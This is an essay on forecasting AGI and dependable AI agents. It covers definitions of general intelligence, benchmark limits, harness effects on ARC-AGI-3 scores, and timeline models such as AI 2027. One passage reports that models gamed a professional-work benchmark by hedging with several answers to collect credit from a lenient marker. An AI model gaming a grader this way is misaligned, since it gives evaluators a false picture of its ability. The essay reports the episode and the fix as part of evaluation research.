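# When AI agents will be consistent across domains, and when general intelligence will work in the real world

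## The two milestones and how forecasts of them are stated

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often ask when two milestones will be reached. The first is AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on somebody's behalf, working dependably in many different fields. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do real jobs as well as it does tests. Answers range from "already here" to several decades from now. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from forecasters using one word for different events and from readers taking a date to mean more than the forecaster meant.

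### One job, done by four systems

Keeping the accounts of a firm with twenty employees for a year means recording invoices and payments, reconciling the books each month (comparing them with the bank statements and explaining the differences), entering costs the firm has run up but not yet paid, and then closing the month, which fixes its figures for the owner and the tax office. The work is repetitive, but circumstances change. A supplier may change its terms, a customer may dispute a bill, or the one person who understood the old van lease may leave. A mistake in January also carries into later months, because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance.

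A chatbot can answer questions about this job. The owner types in a question about the van lease, reads the reply and then does the work alone. Book knowledge is hardly the obstacle: GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams, as Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, recall. But the chatbot has not seen the firm's books, and the owner may act on a wrong answer. City AM's *Businesses are suffering financial losses from faulty AI advice* reports a survey in which half of British accountants and bookkeepers said that businesses had lost money through such mistakes. (The survey came from Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, so the figure needs some caution.)

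An agent that often succeeds can open the accounting software, read the bank statements and post the entries itself. Most of its work is right, but nobody can tell beforehand which part is wrong, so an accountant has to check all of it. Some firms already work this way. Jake Shuster, finance chief of the healthcare company Garner Health, says in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generates everything from the bank reconciliations to the monthly close. His company has nearly 750 employees and four people in accounting, and those four still need to know what good accounts look like. The checking can be hard, because a reviewer who looks for broken formulas will miss most of the best agents' errors. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, misreading the task or lacking professional judgement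 caused 85% of the wrong attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, while faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused only 13%.

With a consistent agent, the accountant could check only a sample and the cases the agent flags as doubtful. The agent's monthly accuracy would have to be very high to get through a full year without an error. If it gets each monthly close right 90% of the time, and an error in one month has no bearing on the next, the chance of twelve correct closes in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%. At 99% a month the chance is about 89%, so the agent would still make at least one error in roughly one year out of nine.

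A generally intelligent system would do the job much as a good human bookkeeper does. The owner would tell it to "look after the money" and leave the rest to it. Over the year it would learn which customers pay late, notice odd expense claims from a manager and work out whom to tell, and adapt when the tax rules change in July. The next year the owner could put it in charge of the warehouse schedule instead.

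### The two milestones

The first milestone is the consistent multi-domain agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks in many fields and succeeds nearly every time, so that nobody has to check all of its work. There is no agreed percentage for "nearly every time", and no single one would work, because a success rate that is good enough for first drafts of advertisements would be far too low for payroll. A practical sign is how much authority people give the system. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the software company Aptitude, told The Daily Upside that asking AI for a recommendation, having it prepare an entry for a person to approve and letting it act alone carry different levels of risk. He wants the approval step first. The milestone is reached roughly when careful managers, in finance and in other fields, would drop that step for most of the work.

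Real-world generality, the second milestone, is the ability to do most human work under ordinary conditions, including unclear goals, other people, change over time and mistakes with serious consequences. These conditions make work hard to learn as well as hard to do. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin gives the example of a chief executive, who has to decide what deserves attention, sees the effects of a choice only after weeks, months or years, and may still not know whether it was right. AI companies have much less to train a model on for this kind of work than for programming, where a computer can run the code to test whether it works.

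Benchmark generality, by contrast, means high scores on a broad set of tests with fixed tasks and fixed scoring. A system can have it and still fail at the firm's accounts. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test makers need tasks they can score mechanically as success or failure, which selects for clear-cut work. How much this matters in practice is one of the main disputes between forecasters.

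The two milestones need not arrive together. An agent might meet the first by doing thousands of well-defined tasks in many fields without error, but miss the second because it can't run anything for a year. The reverse order is harder to picture, though not absurd, since people are general and make plenty of mistakes. A broad system that erred as often as an average employee could do most human work and still need supervision. "AGI" is a looser term than either milestone. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* collects prominent definitions, which differ over which humans and which tasks set the standard.

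### Agents, harnesses, benchmarks and indices

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To post an invoice, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. The model and harness together make up the agent. They usually work in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, the model requests an action, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and gives its answer. In their accounting test, Benchek and colleagues provided 91 tools, including ones for files, e-mail, code and accounting software, and stopped each run after 500 steps or five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They also tried a harness built for accounting work, which blocks repeated requests and assigns small tasks to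 helper agents. It raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points, so in this case performance was limited mostly by the models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The first version of the accounting test had 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each with its month-end books. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks, solved them and drew up about fourteen yes-or-no criteria for each. Another AI model marks the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97% of the criteria. Results can be reported as the share of criteria met or the share of tasks entirely right, and the two can differ widely for the same runs. For example, a reconciliation that meets eleven of fourteen criteria scores 79% on the first measure but counts as wrong on the second.

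Scoring rules also have loopholes. In July 2026 the company Mercor, which makes this and several similar benchmarks, discovered that models were raising their scores on a test of professional work by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The marker gave credit if the right answer appeared, even alongside wrong ones. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fix, which was to make the tasks clearer and use a new marker that gives such hedged answers zero.

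A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses results from about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) at about 147 and GPT-5.4 (released March 2026) at about 156. These scores are not percentages, and no value on the scale marks general intelligence. The index is useful for following a trend because it can keep rising after models reach the top of any single test, but it is a poor guide to kinds of work that its component tests leave out. Forecasters often use it alongside the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

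### How to read a forecast

Most forecasters state a median: the date by which they give the event a 50% chance. A median of 2028 therefore means "as likely as not by the end of 2028". It does not mean "in 2028", and it leaves open how late the event might come. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that the event comes in this period | Chance that it has come by the end |
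|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| 2028 | 20% | 50% |
| 2029–2031 | 15% | 65% |
| 2032–2035 | 10% | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | |

The same forecast can be summarized by three different years. The median is 2028, the most likely single year is 2027, and the mean is about 2034 if the cases in the last row come in 2050 on average. There is also a 25% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2035. Another forecaster with the same median might put that chance at only 5%, and the difference matters to anyone planning a pension or a training course. A forecast that also gives the dates for 25% and 75% is therefore much more useful than a median alone.

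Real forecasts of AI tend to have this lopsided shape, with early dates crowded together and a long tail of late ones. One reason is that the event cannot come before today but can come very late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave another reason in reply to a reader. It expects computing power and human research labour to grow more slowly in later years, so if the event does not come soon, it may take a long time.

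Readers have already confused the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year for the group's central estimate. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's dates had matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He also said that each added detail makes such a scenario more useful to argue about but less likely to come true as written.

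Many forecasts are conditional, very often on there being no deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi states this condition explicitly in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if by the end of 2028 nobody had come close to fully automating AI research *and* nobody had done anything to slow down. He expects later dates if companies or governments limit the pace. The condition can change a forecast a lot, so two people who agree about the technology can quote different years. Suppose the 50% in the table assumes no slowdown, a slowdown has a 30% chance, and it would cut the chance of the event by 2028 to 10%. The overall chance by 2028 is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%, so the unconditional median falls after 2028.

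The last part of a forecast is the event that would resolve it, meaning settle whether it was right. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's yearly review, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and attaches no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), the Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) asks how anyone could score that prediction in a year's time. He also quotes a median of 2050 from an expert panel, for which AGI was defined in writing as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Because only one of the two dates has a definition, we can't say how far they really disagree.

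Even careful wording can shift answers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* better or more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked about automating all *occupations*, the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the gap is hard to justify.

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and predict a narrower event. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Observers could at least check whether this has happened, but it concerns only programming at a handful of companies, and it could happen before a sensible business owner would trust an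 AI with a year's accounts.

### Where agents stood in late 2026

In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take professionals several hours. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the test in January, the best agent scored 24.0%. Only part of the rise comes from the clearer tasks in September's revision. Agents remain weaker at accounting. In July, no model got more than 2.6% of the accounting tasks entirely right in all eight tries. By November, the best model met 71.5% of the criteria on a revised set of 100 tasks, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concluded that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

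People who look at results like these hold four main positions on the dates. Some say general intelligence is already here. Others expect AI to take over programming and then AI research in 2027 or 2028, with general intelligence soon after. A third group expects dependable agents first and general intelligence within about ten years. A fourth expects general intelligence to take several decades.

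## Definitions of general intelligence, and the view that it has arrived

Some definitions of general intelligence measure how many situations a system can cope with, or how it compares with people across a list of abilities. Others measure how fast it learns something new, or how much paid work it can do. The AI systems of 2026 do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

### Five ways to define it

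The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains, they made this precise by taking every environment that a computer could simulate and adding up the agent's rewards, with more weight on the simpler environments:

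Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces that environment. A 10-bit environment gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit one about one in a million. The measure puts everything from a simple reflex to a theoretically perfect agent on one scale, without using people as the standard. Nobody can calculate it, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg's own forecasts use a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", which means doing the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

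*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, compares AI with human workers instead. It separates performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard (both quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). A "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. "Skilled" means that an AI accountant is compared with accountants, not with people in general. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but Morris and colleagues do not require them (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

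On this scale, the Go program AlphaGo is a narrow "Virtuoso", and the general systems of about 2024 reach only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports those ratings but objects to sorting every system into "narrow" or "general", and proposes five grades of generality instead. The scale also lacks an agreed list of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, concedes that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

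Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to supply such a list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from mental tests and which divides human cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. They turned these abilities into ten domains, adapted human tests to each, and made each domain worth ten points out of a hundred.

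| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so their total scores are out of date, but the profile of scores still illustrates well what researchers mean by "jagged" abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, a gap that would force a bookkeeper to relearn the firm every day.

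The profile has an advantage over looser definitions, because an AI company can't rewrite a theory of human cognition to suit its latest model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants this but finds a lot of discretion in how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and set the conditions for memory. The version of the theory described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues choose to leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch. The total score can also mislead, because a system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would score 90% but couldn't run a firm's accounts for a year.

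François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that scores of this kind measure the wrong thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can give a system skill through enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. He would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it already knows and how much practice it gets. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, follows him in defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

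OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of the five definitions, this is the closest to real-world generality, because paid work comes with all its usual difficulties and "autonomous" rules out a system that needs someone to direct each step. It is also demanding, because the AI has to do better than people and economically valuable work, taken literally, includes physical work such as bricklaying.

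All five definitions assume that a system could be general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that even people are. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the language-model approach, co-wrote the paper. They argue that evolution made humans good at what survival required, and that we don't notice what we are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because people are bad at it, as any decent chess program shows. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

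They are probably right about that, but it matters little for the forecasts, because a machine that could do most human jobs would change the economy just as much if it were called "specialized". Their paper more usefully distinguishes systems that can do many tasks straight away from systems that can learn to do them. Morris and colleagues measure what a system can already do, while Chollet measures its ability to learn. An employer needs both, because some of next year's tasks don't exist yet.

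### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmark generality, which is a matter of scores on fixed tests, is evidence of real-world generality only to the extent that the conditions missing from the tests make little difference to the work. Five are usually missing, or present only in a weak form:

- Unclear goals. A test has a question and a rule for what counts as a good answer.
- Other people. Colleagues forget to send receipts, and some people lie.
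- Long duration. Most test runs end within hours.
- Costly errors. A wrong answer on a test loses a mark, but a wrong payroll run leaves people unpaid.
- Change. Test makers keep the tasks the same so that they can compare scores.

Test makers have good reason to leave these things out, since a test that included them all would be slow, expensive and hard to repeat. But the omissions limit what anyone can infer from the results. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that removing context makes it hard to tell a system that generalizes from one that only recognizes familiar patterns.

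Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also distrust fixed sets of tasks. They compared models' results on the first two ARC-AGI tests with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that people did not always prefer the model with the higher ARC score. They propose drawing tasks from a broad pool that can change over time, ranking them by difficulty, and measuring how a system's success falls as the tasks get harder.

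Take three invented systems and four levels of difficulty:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average | Generality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.41 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.63 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.45 |

A and B have the same average, but A is much easier to employ, because a manager can hand it everything up to level 2 and keep the rest, while B might fail at anything. The evenness that Dhar and colleagues want is therefore steady success up to some level of difficulty, not equal scores on every task. Their formula measures this by how far a system's successes spread along the scale of difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes, then the squared spread is the sum of (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) over all levels. Generality is one divided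 by the spread.

Row C shows a flaw in the formula. The system that never fails gets the lowest score, because its successes cover the whole scale. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing systems with about the same overall success. Somebody also has to rank the tasks by difficulty, which is awkward because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. Still, the idea behind the formula is good for the first milestone, which is about what work people can safely stop checking.

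### One model, two scores

A September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the conditions of a test can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the agent has never seen. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan its moves. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

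When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness was different. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

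| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its context preserved than at the highest setting without it. OpenAI had explained why in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that preserving context helps.

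Astra's 62.7% is the score to use when comparing models, because it comes from the common harness. Sol had scored 7.8% on that harness, so Astra was a very large advance. On the common harness, Astra has to decide for itself what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with the features its maker designed for it. In a run with those features, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Many reports compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web did this in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

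That headline is only partly right. A harness that preserves memory can't solve a game by itself, and OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. An employer would be buying the whole agent, so the higher figure is arguably fairer for practical purposes, though it is less useful for ranking models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the common one. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is correct, a good enough harness nearly eliminates the difference between the two models on this test.

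Neither score shows that Astra can do most human work. ARC-AGI-3 partly restores one of the five missing conditions, because the agent has to discover the goal, but that goal is fixed. The games follow deterministic rules, nobody else takes part, and a bad move does no harm beyond using up moves. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

### The case that it is already here

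OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on the same day, telling reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ending the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

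The best reading of this is that general intelligence comes gradually, so any exact arrival date is arbitrary. Brockman said something similar in a later post, allowing that the AGI era might begin with "this model, the last one, or the next one". That view is reasonable, but forecasters can't score it. OpenAI does have a written definition of AGI, but its launch materials make no formal claim to have met it, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. The materials report scores of 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, which hardly establish that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of such claims, replied that "declaring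 victory without a definition simply muddies the waters", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, had made a much more careful argument in *Nature* in February. The four start from the fact that we credit individual people with general intelligence. No individual is free of errors, masters every field or makes revolutionary discoveries, so they argue that it would be unfair to require any of that from a machine. We also judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the evidence builds up. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, the lowest level of evidence the four use is adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time,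 more often than they did the real humans. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The best language models have reached both levels. The top level is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human reaches either. The four conclude that if we apply the same standard to models as to people, the models have general intelligence too.

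The argument answers some weak objections. Language models make things up, but people have false memories, and nobody thinks this makes people unintelligent. Other objections are harder to answer. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noticed that the definition seems to shift. The article first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics bring up tasks that need a body, it calls requiring them a bias in favour of humans.

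The same difficulty arises in tasks that don't require a body. Todd lists things that AI did worse than almost all people, including managing anything that lasts more than a couple of days, dealing with someone who is trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. He wrote before Astra, and his list is already becoming outdated. He said that frontier models couldn't beat Pokémon, a children's game, but by July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Most of the other items involve the conditions that benchmarks leave out, so exam results and olympiad medals can't show that AI has mastered them.

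Critics also say that a language model doesn't set goals of its own. Chen and his co-authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. That may be a good answer about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't help with either milestone, because both require a system that can also carry out tasks, such as following up on late invoices.

Another group of objections concerns how the models get their answers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also in the Daily Nous discussion, points out that an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right replies without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to judge language models by their fluent text, since engineers built them to produce it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in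 which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often agreed with people's, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident.

If the question is only what AI can do, the inner process shouldn't matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Legg and Hutter write that if an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, "that is all that matters". Salvaggio accepts that with code, which either runs or doesn't, behaving as if one can program is hard to tell apart from programming.

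But the process does matter as evidence. When a person passes an accounting exam, we can guess a lot about what else they can do, because we know a lot about people who pass exams. A model with the same mark may lack abilities that every human candidate has. So drawing different conclusions from identical results isn't necessarily prejudice. This seems to me the weakest point in the *Nature* argument, which depends on reading the same evidence in the same way for people and models. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, avoids part of the problem by claiming less. He says that a "jagged" general intelligence has arrived, with expert-level ability in many cognitive tasks, and that it should be judged by what it does.

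Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay subtitled "This is AGI", makes the most practical case. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which takes knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep trying until something works. It argues that long-running agents have now added the ability to keep trying. In its example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, realizes that job titles don't show who is good, and turns to conference talks instead. It checks which speakers have a following on Twitter, looks for signs that one of them might want to change jobs, and drafts an e-mail to her, all in 31 minutes.

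The example improves on most benchmarks in that the goal is vague and the agent has to change its approach. But it stops at the draft, so it doesn't show whether the candidate replies or turns out to be any good, which is what the founder is paying to find out. Sequoia is also a venture capital firm writing for founders whose companies it might fund, so it has a commercial interest in enthusiasm about agents. It does acknowledge that its definition is a functional one from investors, that agents sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", and that they can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. Sequoia's suggestion of hiring as a test of AGI is sensible, but few business owners would think they had hired a bookkeeper if they had to check the work every half hour.

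## The forecast for 2027 and 2028

The people who expect general intelligence soonest focus on AI development itself, rather than on how well agents do work such as accounting. They argue that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will quickly learn to do other work. The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of the year. By early 2028, it is superintelligent.

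The scenario uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The fictional company reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 with a later model. The multiplier includes only progress from better methods, not from buying more chips.

### From programmers to experts

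The first step is the Automated Coder, which takes over a leading AI company's programming. An AI researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on the company's chips and interprets the result. Automating the coding shortens that cycle, but the chips run no faster. The company soon has more experiments ready than it can run, and its progress depends on picking the good ones.

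The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this skill "research taste", which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher and no longer needs people for any part of the research.

The automated researchers can then build their own successors. Each generation is better at research than the one before, and can also work on AI's remaining weaknesses in other areas. The last step is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would meet both milestones, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

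None of these steps requires ordinary firms to adopt agents, because the automated researchers work inside one company, on its own code and chips. The owner of the twenty-person firm might still be checking an agent's reconciliations in the spring and find a fully capable AI bookkeeper on sale by Christmas. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. But outsiders can hardly test the forecast, because most of the relevant evidence is inside a few companies.

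An AI bookkeeper can also be on sale before businesses use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI does half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap will be shorter than ten years. He gives that first AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, which is later than in the scenario.

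### How the model works

The group's dates come partly from a computer model based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better methods let a company train an equally good AI with a third of the computing power, and the company also doubles its computing power, its effective compute rises sixfold. The model converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that every tenfold rise adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the most advanced AIs at 161 points, with the top score rising by 15 points a year.

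The rest of the model is a loop. Human researchers and AI agents supply labour, which the company combines with chips to run experiments. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The lessons make the software more efficient, so effective compute rises, and the AI gets better at coding and at choosing the next experiments. The loop slows as good ideas become harder to find, and the supply of chips limits the number of experiments however quickly the code is written.

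Whether the loop runs away depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes six months. If every later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take less than 17 months. Even an endless series would take only 20 months (6 ÷ 0.3), so progress would keep accelerating until it reached some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, five take nearly four years. In December 2025, with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the middle case, counting improvements in taste alone. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

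Each simulation is one run of the model, with values drawn at random from the ranges a forecaster finds plausible. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model's first version predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive from the trend in the length of tasks that AI completes. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, objected that the result was extremely sensitive to one guess, whether successive doublings of task length get easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that guess could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

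### A worked extrapolation

In August the forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift, which is easier to interpret. It is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1, assuming that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder.

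The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | March 2030 |

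The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's own employees. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thinks that range is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Switching between the two figures moves the date by only 20 months, even though they differ by more than a factor of three. A doubling time twice as long moves it by about as much. The five-month estimate of the doubling time rests partly on the same employees' impressions. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubts those impressions in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose author would "radically shorten" his timelines if the fourfold figure were real.

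Each forecaster then adjusted the full model's output by judgement. Their medians for the Automated Coder moved as follows:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August range (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

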